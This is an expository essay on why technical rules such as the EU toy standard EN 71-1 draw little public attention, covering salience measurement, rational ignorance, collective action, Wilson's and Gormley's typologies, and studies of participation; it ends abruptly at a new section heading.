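# Why technical regulation draws little public attention, and what that means for AI safety standards

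## What regulation, technical standards and political salience are

Regulation is the body of binding rules by which governments control what people and firms may make, sell and do. Legislatures usually write only the broad duties, and government agencies add much of the binding detail through a process called rulemaking. Standards bodies supply a good deal more of the detail. These are usually private organisations in which experts agree on technical standards, documents that specify how to make a product, run a test or manage a process. A familiar claim is that the more technical a rule is, the less public attention it gets, and the more officials, experts and the firms concerned settle it among themselves.

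Morgan and Ibsen (2021) argue in *Quiet Politics and the power of business* that no policy issue is quiet by nature, but that public noise becomes less likely "the more technical an issue gets". This conclusion sums up a handful of country case studies, so it is a considered judgment rather than a measured relationship. Testing it requires some idea of where technical rules come from and a definition of public attention precise enough to measure.

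### From a law to a test in a factory

Take a soft toy with a button eye that might come off. The top of the chain in Europe is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025). Under its Article 5, a toy may not present a risk to health or safety when a child uses it as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". An annex narrows this down. Toys clearly intended for children under 36 months, along with any parts that detach, must be "of such dimensions as to prevent them being swallowed or inhaled". No dimensions follow. (The Regulation replaces a 2009 directive with nearly the same words on this point, and the switch comes in 2030, so today's working chain still hangs from the older text.)

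Lawmakers have already made several choices about toy safety that measurement could not settle. The rule on swallowing mostly covers children under three, although four-year-olds choke too, and older children get a narrower protection against objects that wedge in the mouth or throat. The word "foreseeable" shifts responsibility for a child's misuse from the parent to the manufacturer. On noisy toys, lawmakers conceded that the science of harm to children is imprecise and borrowed a workplace limit: no toy may expose a child to more sound than the level at which employers must start protecting workers. For lead, arsenic and a few other metals, they made a policy choice to set the limit at half of what the relevant scientific body considers safe.

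The next link is a standardisation request, a letter or decision in which the European Commission asks the standards bodies to supply the detail. The European Commission's *Standardisation Mandate Addressed to CEN and CENELEC* (2009) did this for toys. CEN and CENELEC are the two European standards bodies that cover most products. The mandate repeated the duty about swallowing and mentioned a "small parts cylinder test" in connection with packaging for toys sold inside food, but gave no measurements for the test. The Commission also decided some matters itself. It told the drafters to report, as a rule, the highest noise level recorded, which is stricter on manufacturers than an average would be. It allowed four years for new standards on chemicals and noise and two for everything else. The Commission replaced this request in 2022.

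Only the standard itself, EN 71-1, sets a numerical limit for the button eye. A laboratory twists, pulls and drops the toy, then places any part that comes off in a cylinder with a sloping floor, a little over three centimetres wide. If the part fits entirely inside, the toy fails. A committee of experts had to choose that width. A wider cylinder would reject more harmless toys, at a cost to manufacturers and their customers, while a narrower one would pass some parts that can block a child's airway. Data on the size of small children's throats help with this choice, but they don't determine how many rejected toys are worth one prevented death.

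The Commission then decides whether to accept the result. CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting for compliance* (2025), a set of training slides for writers of toy standards, describes outside consultants who may assess a draft up to four times against the Commission's requirements. If the Commission accepts the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and a toy that meets the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The Commission can also accept a standard in part. The European Commission's decision *on harmonised standards for toys drafted in support of Directive 2009/48/EC* (2023) lists EN 71-1 with a restriction on its clauses about wave rollers, a kind of ride-on toy.

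The firm acts last. A manufacturer may certify its own toy if it has applied cited standards covering every relevant hazard; otherwise, it must send the toy to an independent examiner. Standards "are not mandatory in the EU", according to the training slides, but a firm that ignores them spends extra time and money. The firm must also make its own judgments, such as whether a parent would think the toy is meant for a two-year-old, which determines whether the cylinder test applies. The whole chain can still fail. The European Parliament and Council recorded that some toys met all the specific requirements and still proved dangerous, so they gave authorities the power to act against compliant toys.

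In the United States, by contrast, a federal agency may write the technical detail itself and make it binding. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives the example of the federal standard for child car seats, which runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the crash dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). A public debate about that temperature is hard to imagine and unnecessary. But numbers that may merit debate, such as the cylinder's width, appear in the same documents and look much the same to an outsider.

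Lawmakers have good reasons to leave technical detail to standards bodies. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026), a study of how the EU steers the writing of AI standards, notes that legislators lack the necessary expertise and that standards are easier to update than statutes. It also cites a less comfortable reason from earlier scholarship, which is that policymakers may welcome a technical body that can settle sensitive questions away from public scrutiny. If that happens often, the link between technicality and low public attention partly runs in reverse, because some questions would be treated as technical in order to avoid attention.

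This arrangement presumes what Hennessy and Mügge call "a neat division" between political and technical matters. The button eye shows that the division is rough even for toys, and it is rougher for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, contrasts car seats, where engineers understand the relevant measures and tests well, with the terms in the Commission's request for AI standards. One term is the "representativeness" of a dataset, which could be a mathematical, legal or moral question. Another is "robustness", which requires someone to decide how thoroughly to test a system and which situations to test first. Those decisions resemble the choice of the cylinder's width, but there is no agreed measurement to base them on, as there was with the size of a child's throat.

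### What political salience means

Political salience is the weight and attention people give an issue compared with other issues. Pepper Culpepper, the political scientist who coined the term "quiet politics" for policymaking that few voters watch, defines salience as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues" (quoted in the book review *Quiet politics*, 2011). *A review of public issue salience* (Dennison, 2019) found the concept underspecified and at times contradictory in the research literature, so it helps to be precise about what the term excludes.

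Political salience is different from support, awareness and objective importance, in the sense of how many people a problem kills or what it costs. A voter can sincerely tell a pollster that toy safety rules should be stricter and never think about the matter again. Nearly everybody has heard of air traffic control, but in most years hardly anybody ranks it among the country's concerns. A slow poison in drinking water harms people whether or not anyone is worried about it.

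Strength of feeling is the concept easiest to confuse with salience, because both concern how much people care. But an issue can have low salience for the average voter and still have passionate followers. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for the political science site Good Authority (2024), describe "issue publics", small groups of citizens who care intensely about one topic, vote on it, give money and write letters. They use such groups to explain why gun control and legal immigration reform stall in the United States despite majority support. Technical rules often have followers of this kind, including some who are paid to follow them.

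Because salience is relative in Culpepper's definition and people have limited time and attention, an issue can lose salience without anyone changing their mind about it. Kustov and Dennison give the example of a pandemic or an economic crisis that pushes immigration out of voters' thoughts for a while.

### A subject and its rules

People can care a great deal about a subject, such as air safety, while knowing nothing about a rule within it, such as the procedure by which an aviation authority certifies a new flight-control system. This is normal for most technical rules. Parents worry about choking, but very few of them noticed when CEN published a new edition of the toy safety standard EN 71-1 in early 2026. The Toy Association's *Two Revised EN71 Standards Published as Europe Transitions to Toy Safety Regulation* (2026) reported the new edition to the association's members in the toy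 trade.

The claim that technical rules draw little public attention is about the salience of rules, but most of the evidence cited for or against it concerns the salience of subjects. If 80 per cent of parents told a pollster they worry about unsafe toys, that would be no evidence that any of them were following the width of the cylinder used to test toys for choking hazards, or that the committee choosing the width felt watched. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) argues that voters can discipline a government only while it believes they are watching, and that because their attention is limited, they can do so on only a few issues. A government may believe voters are watching when it passes a law on a subject that worries them, but not two years later, when others fill in the law's details.

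The salience of a subject still affects how much attention its rules get, though less directly. Morgan and Ibsen contrast technical standards that are unlikely ever to become noisy with financial regulation before 2008, which was quiet but could always have become noisy because so many people depended on the financial system. People who are worried about a subject will look at a rule if something draws their attention to it. A poll on the subject can't show how often that happens.

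### How researchers measure salience

The oldest and most common measure of political salience is a survey question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and coders sort the answers into categories. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011), Yeager, Larson and colleagues counted more than 450 American surveys that had used the question since 1950.

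Because people can give any answer, their responses vary widely. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports surveys between 2023 and 2025 in which only 6.1 to 7.5 per cent of respondents named inflation, the most frequent answer. In September 2009, Yeager and colleagues found that 49 per cent named the economy or unemployment. The recession explains some of that gap, and the coding probably does too, because a broad category such as "the economy" includes many answers that a narrow one such as "inflation" leaves out.

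The wording of the question matters just as much. Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned 906 American adults to one of four versions. With the traditional wording, 1 per cent named global warming or the environment. The figure was 7 per cent when the question asked about the world instead of the country, and 14 per cent when it asked about the world in the future. The last version asked which future problem would be gravest for the world "if nothing is done to stop it", and 25 per cent named the environment, more than named anything else. Mentions of the economy fell from 49 to 10 per cent across the four wordings. A telephone survey two months later gave much the same contrast between the first version and the last. The new wording steers people towards slow, distant threats, while politicians mostly face voters who are thinking about this year, so these results don't show that the old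 question undercounts real concern. But anyone who wants to know whether the public cares about a future danger should check which question the pollster asked.

The most serious criticism of the Gallup question concerns its meaning. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that it mixes up how important an issue is with how far it is a problem. He starts from a standard model of voting in which each person gives each issue a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The weight is the issue's importance to that person. Whether the issue is a problem depends on something else, the distance between what the person wants and what the person is getting. In its simplest form:

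*important problem = weight × distance between what one wants and what one gets*

The "most important problem" is the issue with the largest product of weight and distance from contentment. Suppose a voter gives air safety a weight of 0.4 and train fares a weight of 0.1. She is entirely content with air safety, is three points away from contentment on fares, and has no other complaints. The product is 0.4 × 0 = 0 for air safety and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for fares, so she names train fares, although air safety matters four times as much to her. Regulation that works well therefore tends to go unmentioned in polls, which is poor evidence that people wouldn't care if it stopped working.

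Wlezien tested the idea on yearly Gallup answers from 1973 to 2000. He used an index of leading economic indicators as a proxy for economic trouble and Americans' net dislike of Russia as a proxy for foreign threat. Together, the two measures accounted for about 73 per cent of the variation in economic answers, just under 60 per cent of the variation in answers about foreign affairs, and about 68 per cent of the variation in answers about everything else. When the economy got worse, people mentioned military problems less, even though defence had not become less important to them. The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful, because there were fewer than thirty yearly observations and dislike of one country stood in for every foreign threat. The direction is convincing, because when people can name only a single worst problem, more mentions of one issue almost automatically mean fewer mentions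 of others.

Asking people for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not seem to fix this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the two wordings and got very similar answers, which still depended mostly on how bad things were. They concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

Many pollsters prefer a list, from which respondents pick their top three or top five issues. Lists are quick to process and catch concerns that people don't rank first. They also produce much larger numbers. For example, suppose each of 1,000 adults has a private ranking of issues, names the top one when asked an open question, and ticks the top five when given a list.

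| Issue | People ranking it 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Open question | Pick-five list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 300 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 50 | 30% | 75% |
| Health care | 120 | 150 | 130 | 100 | 80 | 12% | 58% |
| Product safety | 10 | 40 | 90 | 140 | 170 | 1% | 45% |

*(Invented figures. The remaining answers go to other issues.)*

Nobody in this public has changed their mind between the two surveys, and both results are accurate. One newspaper could report that only 1 per cent of adults care most about product safety, and another that nearly half put it among their top concerns. The cost of living leads product safety by thirty to one on the open question but by only five to three on the list. The gap between the two surveys' results would probably be wider in real surveys, since a list reminds people of issues they would not have thought of unprompted.

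The length of the list also matters. If people picked five issues at random from a list of ten, about half of them would pick any given issue, so 45 per cent would be slightly below chance. On a list of twenty, chance gives 25 per cent, so 45 would be well above it. A percentage from a list means little unless the reader knows how many issues people could pick and how many they were shown.

Low salience figures can also go out of date. Morgan and Ibsen cite a British survey from March 2014 in which only 13 per cent of adults put Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. Two years later Britain voted to leave the European Union, and the issue came to dominate the country's politics.

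All these survey measures track broad subjects rather than specific rules, and that limits them more here than any quirk of wording. Pollsters don't ask about individual clauses, and they would learn nothing if they did. To measure attention to a specific rule, researchers count news stories. This is reasonable because, as Culpepper argues, voters follow what governments do through newspapers, television and social media. A researcher can search for the name of a directive, an agency procedure or a standard and see whether and when general newspapers covered it. The count has to exclude trade publications, or a rule that only the industry is reading about will seem to have public attention. The count measures the supply of news, and Kustov and Dennison point out that nobody has cleanly separated coverage that creates concern from coverage that follows it.

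Search data better reflect what people do unprompted. Google publishes an index of how often people look up a term, scaled so that the busiest moment in the chosen period equals 100. It can show a spike of interest in an obscure rule within hours. But a score of 100 may represent millions of searches or a few thousand, so the index can show when interest peaked but not how large it was. It also doesn't identify the searchers. A small but steady number of searches for "EN 71-1", for example, most likely comes from people who make, test or import toys.

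## Why the public seldom follows regulatory questions

The best-known explanations of public inattention start from the fact that following regulation is worth more to some people than to others. An importer who gets a toy standard wrong can lose a shipment, while a parent who never reads the standard loses nothing she would notice. Reading it wouldn't change the toys in the shops.

### What a voter gains from learning about a rule

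The American economist Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, called the parent's position rational ignorance. His theory assumes that voters want whichever government benefits them most, that getting information takes at least some time, and that a single vote almost never decides an election. A voter multiplies what she would gain from the better government by the chance that her vote decides the election, and she stops learning once the time needed to learn more is worth more to her than the result. In a large electorate, the chance is so small that she stops almost immediately.

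Suppose a rule raises the price of a household product, moving $500 million a year from 100 million people, who lose $5 each, to five firms, which gain $100 million each. A voter would lose $20 over a four-year term. According to the Cato Institute's *Political Ignorance No Bliss*, one vote has about one chance in 100 million of deciding a US presidential race. Even if the election decided whether the rule stayed in force, knowing about the rule would be worth $20 divided by 100 million to her, or one fifty-thousandth of a cent. That is less than the value of the time she would spend reading a headline about it.

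Downs allowed for exceptions. Some people enjoy politics, expect a very close election or want to sway other voters, and lobbyists need information to influence policy directly. Everyone also picks up what he called "free" information, from conversation, the radio or a newspaper in the barber's shop. This helps explain why people know something about war and taxes, even though they have as little incentive to study them as toy standards. Technical rules rarely come up in these settings, and they take longer to understand when they do. Downs thought voters use party ideology as a shortcut instead of studying each issue, but knowing that a party is left-wing gives a voter almost no idea what width it would favor for a choking test.

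The theory's weak point is how much it assumes voters know. Cato Unbound's *Ignorance Yes Rational No* (2013) objects that ignorance is a rational choice only for someone who is aware that her vote hardly counts. The objection is stronger for technical rules, since nobody can weigh the cost of studying a rule she has never heard of. The standard goes unread in either case, but the remedy depends on the reason. A news story about the rule might interest a voter who didn't know about it, but a voter who has decided that such rules aren't worth studying will ignore it.

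The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that voters care only about their own losses. If a voter cares about other consumers as much as herself, the loss at stake is $2 billion over four years, and a one-in-100-million chance of preventing it is worth $20. That might justify an hour's reading, but only if the parties disagreed about the rule and the election settled it, and parties rarely campaign on technical rules.

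### Who finds it worth organising

People can influence a rule by lobbying together as well as by voting. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with large stakes do this far more readily than large groups with small stakes. He assumed that whatever a group wins goes to all its members, including those who did nothing, and that each member weighs her own costs against her own gains. Each member is therefore tempted to leave the work to others.

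Suppose that, for the same rule, a $1 million campaign by either side raises that side's chance of getting its way by ten percentage points.

| | Stake per year | Value of the better chance | Worth paying $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer | $5 | $0.50 | No |
| All 100 million consumers | $500 million | $50 million | Yes, if they could act as one |
| One firm | $100 million | $10 million | Yes, even alone |
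| All five firms | $500 million | $50 million | Yes |

*(Invented figures.)*

The two sides have the same amount at stake. Any one of the five firms could pay for the entire campaign alone and come out $9 million ahead in the first year. The consumers would need only one cent each, but collecting each cent would cost more than a cent. If influence grows in proportion to money, a consumer's cent also adds only about half a millionth of a cent to her expected savings.

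The existence of consumer and environmental groups is an obvious problem for Olson's argument. His answer was that large groups can attract members with private benefits, such as a magazine or cheap insurance, but plenty of people give money to causes because they believe in them. His argument still holds as a narrower claim that business interests are more likely to organise than broad public ones. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, counts 13,776 organised interests in a 2006 directory of Washington lobbyists. Corporations and trade or professional associations made up about 52 per cent and public-interest groups 4 per cent, although the number of public-interest groups had more than doubled since 1981. A directory can't show how much each group spent or won, but the imbalance is in the direction Olson predicted.

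Unorganised voters also have some influence even when they take no action. Politicians may protect them for fear that they will become angry before the next election. This influence is strongest when voters can trace a harm to whoever caused it, but an extra $5 a year on household shopping is very hard to trace.

### Limited room on the agenda

Governments have limited attention too. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts from the observation that people can consciously attend to only one thing at a time, and a legislature or president to only a few large issues. Thousands of other issues still need decisions, and separate communities of officials, committee members, firms and outside experts handle them simultaneously and mostly out of sight. On this account, a large government copes with its workload by leaving most issues to these specialists most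 of the time, with little wider attention.

A community of specialists can become what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call a "policy monopoly", in which a single interest dominates and a favorable public image protects its position. Specialists had such a monopoly over American civilian nuclear power while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents linked the technology to danger and environmental damage.

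Policy can change quickly once an issue gets attention beyond specialists. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together in the United States. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together, and crime policy went back to the specialists. Baumgartner and Jones don't claim to know which of the three drove the others, so the episode shows that attention and large policy changes can occur together, but not that public attention came first.

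Limited attention explains why most issues must stay with specialists, but the theory's main gap is that it doesn't explain which ones. Changes in how an issue is portrayed and in which institutions handle it are part of the answer, but they are much easier to spot afterwards than in advance.

Issues that do get public attention tend not to keep it. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. At first, only experts and a few interest groups worry about a bad condition. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is nonetheless confident that the problem can be solved. People gradually learn that a solution would cost a lot of money and require sacrifices, often from large groups who benefit from the present arrangement. They become discouraged or bored, and a newer issue draws their attention. Finally, the problem enters a long period of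 reduced attention, in which interest occasionally revives and the agencies created during the excitement continue their work.

Downs thought a problem goes through the cycle only if it hurts a minority (usually less than 15 per cent of the population), arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. Many technical hazards fit this description well.

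Downs based the cycle on his impression of events, without measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. Almost every policy area had a peak decade, which differed between areas. Environmental policy, for example, had 67 per cent of its activity in the 1970s. The peaks came during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, showed no such rise. Changes to federal bodies measure the government's attention more directly than the public's, and a growing government would produce some of the increase anyway. Still, the results support Downs's account of a surge in attention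 that later falls but stays above its earlier level.

### The detail comes later

The cycle is a particular problem for technical rules because legislatures tend to act near the peak of public interest, and drafters may then have years to finish the details, as they did for toys. If interest halved every six months (a hypothetical rate), less than 2 per cent would remain after three years.

The issue also moves from parliament, where a vote gives reporters a date, two sides and a result, to a drafting committee that meets for several years to discuss individual clauses. The explanation therefore assumes that public interest fades before the drafting ends and that few journalists cover the committee.

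However, lawmakers can write demanding technical standards into the law while voters are watching, so leaving the detail until later is partly their own choice. Sabatier's *Regulatory Policy-Making* (1977) notes that in the 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, Congress itself set the 1975 car emission standards, and made them so strict that manufacturers would have to develop new technology.

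Rulemaking can attract public attention. When the US Labor Department proposed new rules on overtime pay in 2015, it received about 155,000 comments, according to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*. Some of those came from organised mail campaigns, and overtime is an unusually easy subject, since workers know whether they are getting it. A proposal on how to calibrate a noise meter would be unlikely to draw as many comments.

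### Four kinds of regulatory politics

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson applied Olson's contrast between small and large groups to regulation. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on his 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson doubted the economists' view that industries generally capture their regulators, so in the late 1970s he sent students to study how government agencies actually set policy. He classified policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits go to a few or many.

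| | Benefits concentrated on a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Interest-group politics: workplace safety rules, with unions against employers | Entrepreneurial politics: the 1970 clean air law, with polluting industries paying for everyone's air |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics: US airline regulation from 1938, with passengers paying for the airlines' comfort | Majoritarian politics: the Sherman Antitrust Act, with no well-organised group on either side |

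The invented $5 rule is an example of client politics, and airline regulation was a larger, real one. Until the late 1970s, the US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. It consistently resisted new airlines and lower fares, so air travellers, who were largely unorganised, paid more.

The table leaves out technical difficulty, though William Gormley's later scheme includes complexity. People also ignore policies that are easy to understand. American sugar subsidies raise the price of sugar and the growers receive the money, but consumers ignore them because each consumer loses so little. Some of the inattention blamed on technicality probably comes from small individual stakes, and would remain if the rule were rewritten in plain English.

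Wilson's categories are also less fixed than the table suggests. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, points out that they classify changes in policy, by whether each change concentrates or disperses costs and benefits. The same programme can therefore fall into different categories at different times. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* treats the creation of Social Security, the American state pension, in 1935 as roughly majoritarian, and today's attempts to cut it as entrepreneurial, because pensioners have since organised. The chapter also drops Wilson's distinction altogether. It argues that the distribution of costs and benefits is itself a product of politics, so an analyst should ask which sides have organised.

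The argument above has trouble explaining entrepreneurial politics, where the firms that will bear a law's costs have strong reason to fight it and the people who will benefit have almost no reason to notice. If the $5 rule is reversed, so that five firms pay and 100 million people gain, the same arithmetic implies that such laws should hardly ever pass. Most fail, but some do pass, including the 1970 clean air law.

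Someone has to do the work of organising the public for reasons of their own, such as votes, a career or conviction. Sabatier criticises campaigners who blamed Congress and federal officials for being timid about air pollution in the 1960s, because virtually no organised support existed then for a bolder policy. He reports that the officials and Senator Edmund Muskie adopted an aggressive policy after making extensive efforts to build that support, which helped to produce the public demand.

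Other methods take less work. The US tax reform of 1986 closed dozens of loopholes at once and used the promise of lower tax rates to recruit well-organised supporters, which turned an entrepreneurial fight into a contest between interest groups. Sometimes a focusing event, such as a sudden disaster or scandal, draws the public's attention. Occasionally officials act more or less alone. Education officials initiated the Obama administration's "gainful employment" rule without a pressure group behind them. The rule cut off federal student loans to colleges whose students did not graduate or find jobs, and the colleges opposed it vigorously.

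Victories like these are fragile. Opponents of a rule usually respond to public pressure by asking for more study and waiting, and the time between passing a law and writing its detailed rules gives them a delay even if they don't ask for one. The theories of Downs, Olson and Wilson explain why a rule that costs a few firms a lot usually fails, but a stubborn senator can sometimes get one passed anyway.

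### Naturally dull, or kept dull?

If a senator can draw public attention to air pollution, someone else may be able to keep that attention low. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that students of power had missed this because they looked only at open disputes. They used "nondecision-making" for situations in which prevailing values, accepted procedures and existing power "effectively prevent certain grievances from developing into full-fledged issues". If this happens, low public attention is weak evidence that people are content.

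One example is a small American town whose school administrators had serious complaints but kept quiet, even though nobody had voted them down or told them to stop. They knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled matters by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves.

The case also shows why the idea is hard to pin down. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) rightly objects that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate covert control by particular people from a general bias in how a community works. If a trade association persuades officials to quietly drop a proposal, somebody could expose it. But if a procedure happens to suit insiders, there may be no one to blame, and exposing the insiders wouldn't change the procedure.

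Morgan and Ibsen also argue that actors create salience by controlling the agenda from above and mobilising people from below, and they draw on cases from several countries. In Switzerland, executive pay drew little public attention until the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and the public learned how well its managers had been paid. Campaigners gathered 100,000 signatures for a popular vote, which they won in 2013 with 67.9 per cent despite opposition from business. In Denmark, employers and union leaders negotiated labour deals quietly until the media and critics within the unions publicised who would lose from them. Union members then rejected several of the deals.

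The most telling example for technical rules comes from Germany, where businesses drew public attention to the rules on how much capital banks must hold. These rules are very dry, but they became a public matter once banks told smaller firms and trade unions that strict rules would make it harder for ordinary businesses to borrow. The resulting campaign helped to loosen the EU's requirements.

Political actors have less success when they try to reduce public attention to an issue that is already prominent. After the Brexit referendum, the EU, business groups and several British politicians argued that the withdrawal agreement needed detailed technical work away from constant publicity, but they could not get the subject out of public view. It is presumably far easier to keep attention low when the public already finds an issue dull.

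These cases show that an issue's nature alone doesn't determine how much attention it gets. They can't show that every issue could draw wide public attention, because Morgan and Ibsen mostly describe issues that did or plainly might have. People also already understand executive pay and wages, whereas nobody has yet found a way to present the width of a test cylinder that would lead to large protests.

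Evidence can help show whether people ignore a particular rule because it is dull or because they have not heard about it. In the simplest test, a researcher would explain the rule and its consequences in plain language to a random sample of people, then see whether they rank it above other issues or take some small action, such as signing a petition. If they remain bored, the rule is probably dull by nature. If they become angry, they had been silent because they lacked information, though this would not show that anyone had kept it from them. People in a survey also pay more attention than they would at home.

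Supporters of a self-serving measure may rush it through before the press notices or hide it in a much larger bill. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* lists both as standard tactics. Supporters would have little reason to use them if they expected the public to ignore the measure anyway. A company memo recommending a quieter forum would therefore be good evidence that the company thought the issue could attract public attention, whether or not it was right. Legislators also avoid some subjects. Policy & Politics' *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (2024) reports that committee chairs sometimes turn to contentious issues they had previously avoided. The statistical pattern behind this is short-lived, and clearest for the environment, science and technology, and international affairs, but it suggests that some issues had been kept off the agenda until then.

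Comparing places is harder but more persuasive. If two towns have the same hazard and only one of them debates it, the hazard's dullness can't explain the difference. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compares two neighbouring, similarly polluted steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where US Steel dominated the local economy, did not act until 1962. Any two towns also differ in other ways, so the method needs many more than two, but it can detect influence that leaves no written record.

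The most effective way to suppress a grievance may involve no action at all. Critics objected that a nondecision is invisible, and Bachrach and Baratz replied that researchers can still observe the grievance behind it. Somebody knows about the harm, has thought about raising it and has decided not to bother. The school administrators would never have appeared in the minutes of a town meeting, so a researcher would have had to ask them.

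## Who takes part when rules are technical and little noticed

Researchers have studied who takes part in making technical rules by counting letters, comments, attendance lists and lawsuits. People who keep quiet about a rule leave few such records. Most of the records come from business, though the size of the imbalance varies considerably from one set of rules to another, and scholars disagree about how much it matters. Taking part also does not guarantee success, since a firm can submit many comments and have all of them rejected.

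### Attention and difficulty together

James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who benefits and who bears the burden, whereas the political scientist William Gormley sorted regulatory issues by their salience (how much attention they get) and complexity (how hard they are to understand). In *Regulatory Issue Networks in a Federal System*, Gormley (1986) argued that these two factors together produce four common patterns, each with its own participants, grounds for deciding and way of going wrong.

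| Pattern | Salience | Complexity | Who takes part | Typical failing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hearing room** | High | Low | Citizen groups, politicians, reporters, the firms affected | Officials please the crowd and neglect cost or evidence | Who gets overtime pay |
| **Operating room** | High | High | Scientists and senior officials, with politicians and the press watching | The public is anxious but can't check the experts | Approving a vaccine in a pandemic |
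| **Board room** | Low | High | Trade associations, large firms, specialist officials | Officials hear only one side | How much capital banks must hold, in a quiet year |
| **Street level** | Low | Low | Inspectors and the people they inspect | Uneven or arbitrary treatment that nobody notices | Restaurant hygiene visits |

*(The names and the two dimensions are Gormley's. The examples and the wording of the other columns are illustrative.)*

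The room names illustrate the difference in public attention. A patient in an operating room cares a great deal about the outcome but can't follow what the surgeon is doing. The people affected by a board meeting may not know it is taking place.

Technical standards usually fall under board room politics, which covers complex issues with low salience. They are complex because specialists write them for other specialists, and their salience stays low because each person has little at stake and drafting is slow. A toy safety law might well fall under hearing room politics, while the width of the test cylinder falls under board room politics. Handing that detail to a standards body therefore moves the question from hearing room to board room politics, although the danger to the child is the same.

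A scandal can draw public attention to a little-noticed technical standard, but it doesn't make the standard easier to understand. People who start following the issue still have to rely on experts to interpret it.

### Testing the scheme

If Gormley's scheme is right, the mix of participants should change with salience and complexity. Barch (2012), in *Grassroots Democracy or Backroom Dealings?*, designed an unusually large test of this, covering 6,372 regulatory proposals that 25 US federal agencies started between 2000 and 2005. Barch collected the data from digitised government publications with partly automated methods, and surveyed the officials who write rules. The aim was to settle when each of two rival theories holds, one centred on elected politicians who try to control their agencies and the other on close communities of specialists like those Baumgartner and Jones described.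 Barch argues that salience and complexity shape who takes part, by what means and with what effect. However, the work was a conference poster, and its abstract gives the design and argument but no results. It shows that a broad test is feasible, but not whether the scheme would pass.

A smaller European study, *Bandwagons and Quiet Corners in Regulatory Governance* (Braun, Albareda and colleagues, 2020), does have results. It covers 47 pieces of EU legislation from 2015 and 2016 on which the European Commission had formally consulted outsiders. The researchers identified 2,656 participating organisations, leaving out private citizens and anonymous replies. The number per law ranged from 1 to 341 and averaged 109.

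Braun and colleagues also measured how varied the participants were. They sorted them into ten types, such as firms, trade unions, citizen groups and research institutes, and calculated an index from the share *p* of participants belonging to each type:

*diversity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₀ ln p₁₀) ÷ ln 10*

The index ranges from 0, when every participant is a firm, to 1, when all ten types of participant are equally common. Nine firms for every citizen group gives 0.14, and an even split between the two gives 0.30. The average law scored about 0.5, roughly what an even split among three types would produce.

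To measure salience, the team counted articles about each law in a handful of outlets that cover EU affairs. To measure complexity, they used a readability formula that gives higher scores to texts with longer sentences and words. They then estimated how each factor related to the number and variety of participants, holding the others constant.

Salient laws drew more participants and a wider variety of them. In the fullest version of the model, doubling the number of articles was associated with about 20 per cent more participants. Each additional consultation instrument, such as an online questionnaire, workshop or expert group, was associated with about 23 per cent more participants and greater variety. More complex texts drew somewhat more participants, though the link faded once the model included the other factors, and they drew no greater variety. Braun and colleagues conclude that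 highly technical regulations seem to demand more input, "but not necessarily from a diverse set of stakeholders".

This partly supports Gormley. Attention seems to bring in new kinds of participants, as his scheme implies, but complexity didn't reduce how many took part. A technical rule may attract many similar organisations.

The measures are rough. The index counts firms, business associations and professional associations as three separate types, so a consultation split evenly among them would score 0.48, close to the average, even if no consumer group took part. Most of the news outlets serve people who already follow Brussels closely, so the salience measure probably reflects attention among insiders more than among voters. The link with consultation instruments is partly a product of the method, because the researchers found many of the participants on the attendance lists of those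 same consultations. The Commission may also consult more widely when it expects more interest. A readability formula would rate "the cylinder is three centimetres wide" as very easy, though few readers could judge whether three centimetres is the right width.

The sample also leans towards regulation that gets more public attention. These were proposals going to the European Parliament and the member governments, comparable to the toy safety law and well above the level of the toy standard. Seventeen laws that otherwise fitted the study had no formal consultation. If public-interest groups are sometimes scarce at this level, they are unlikely to be plentiful on the committees that draft standards.

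### How an American agency writes a rule

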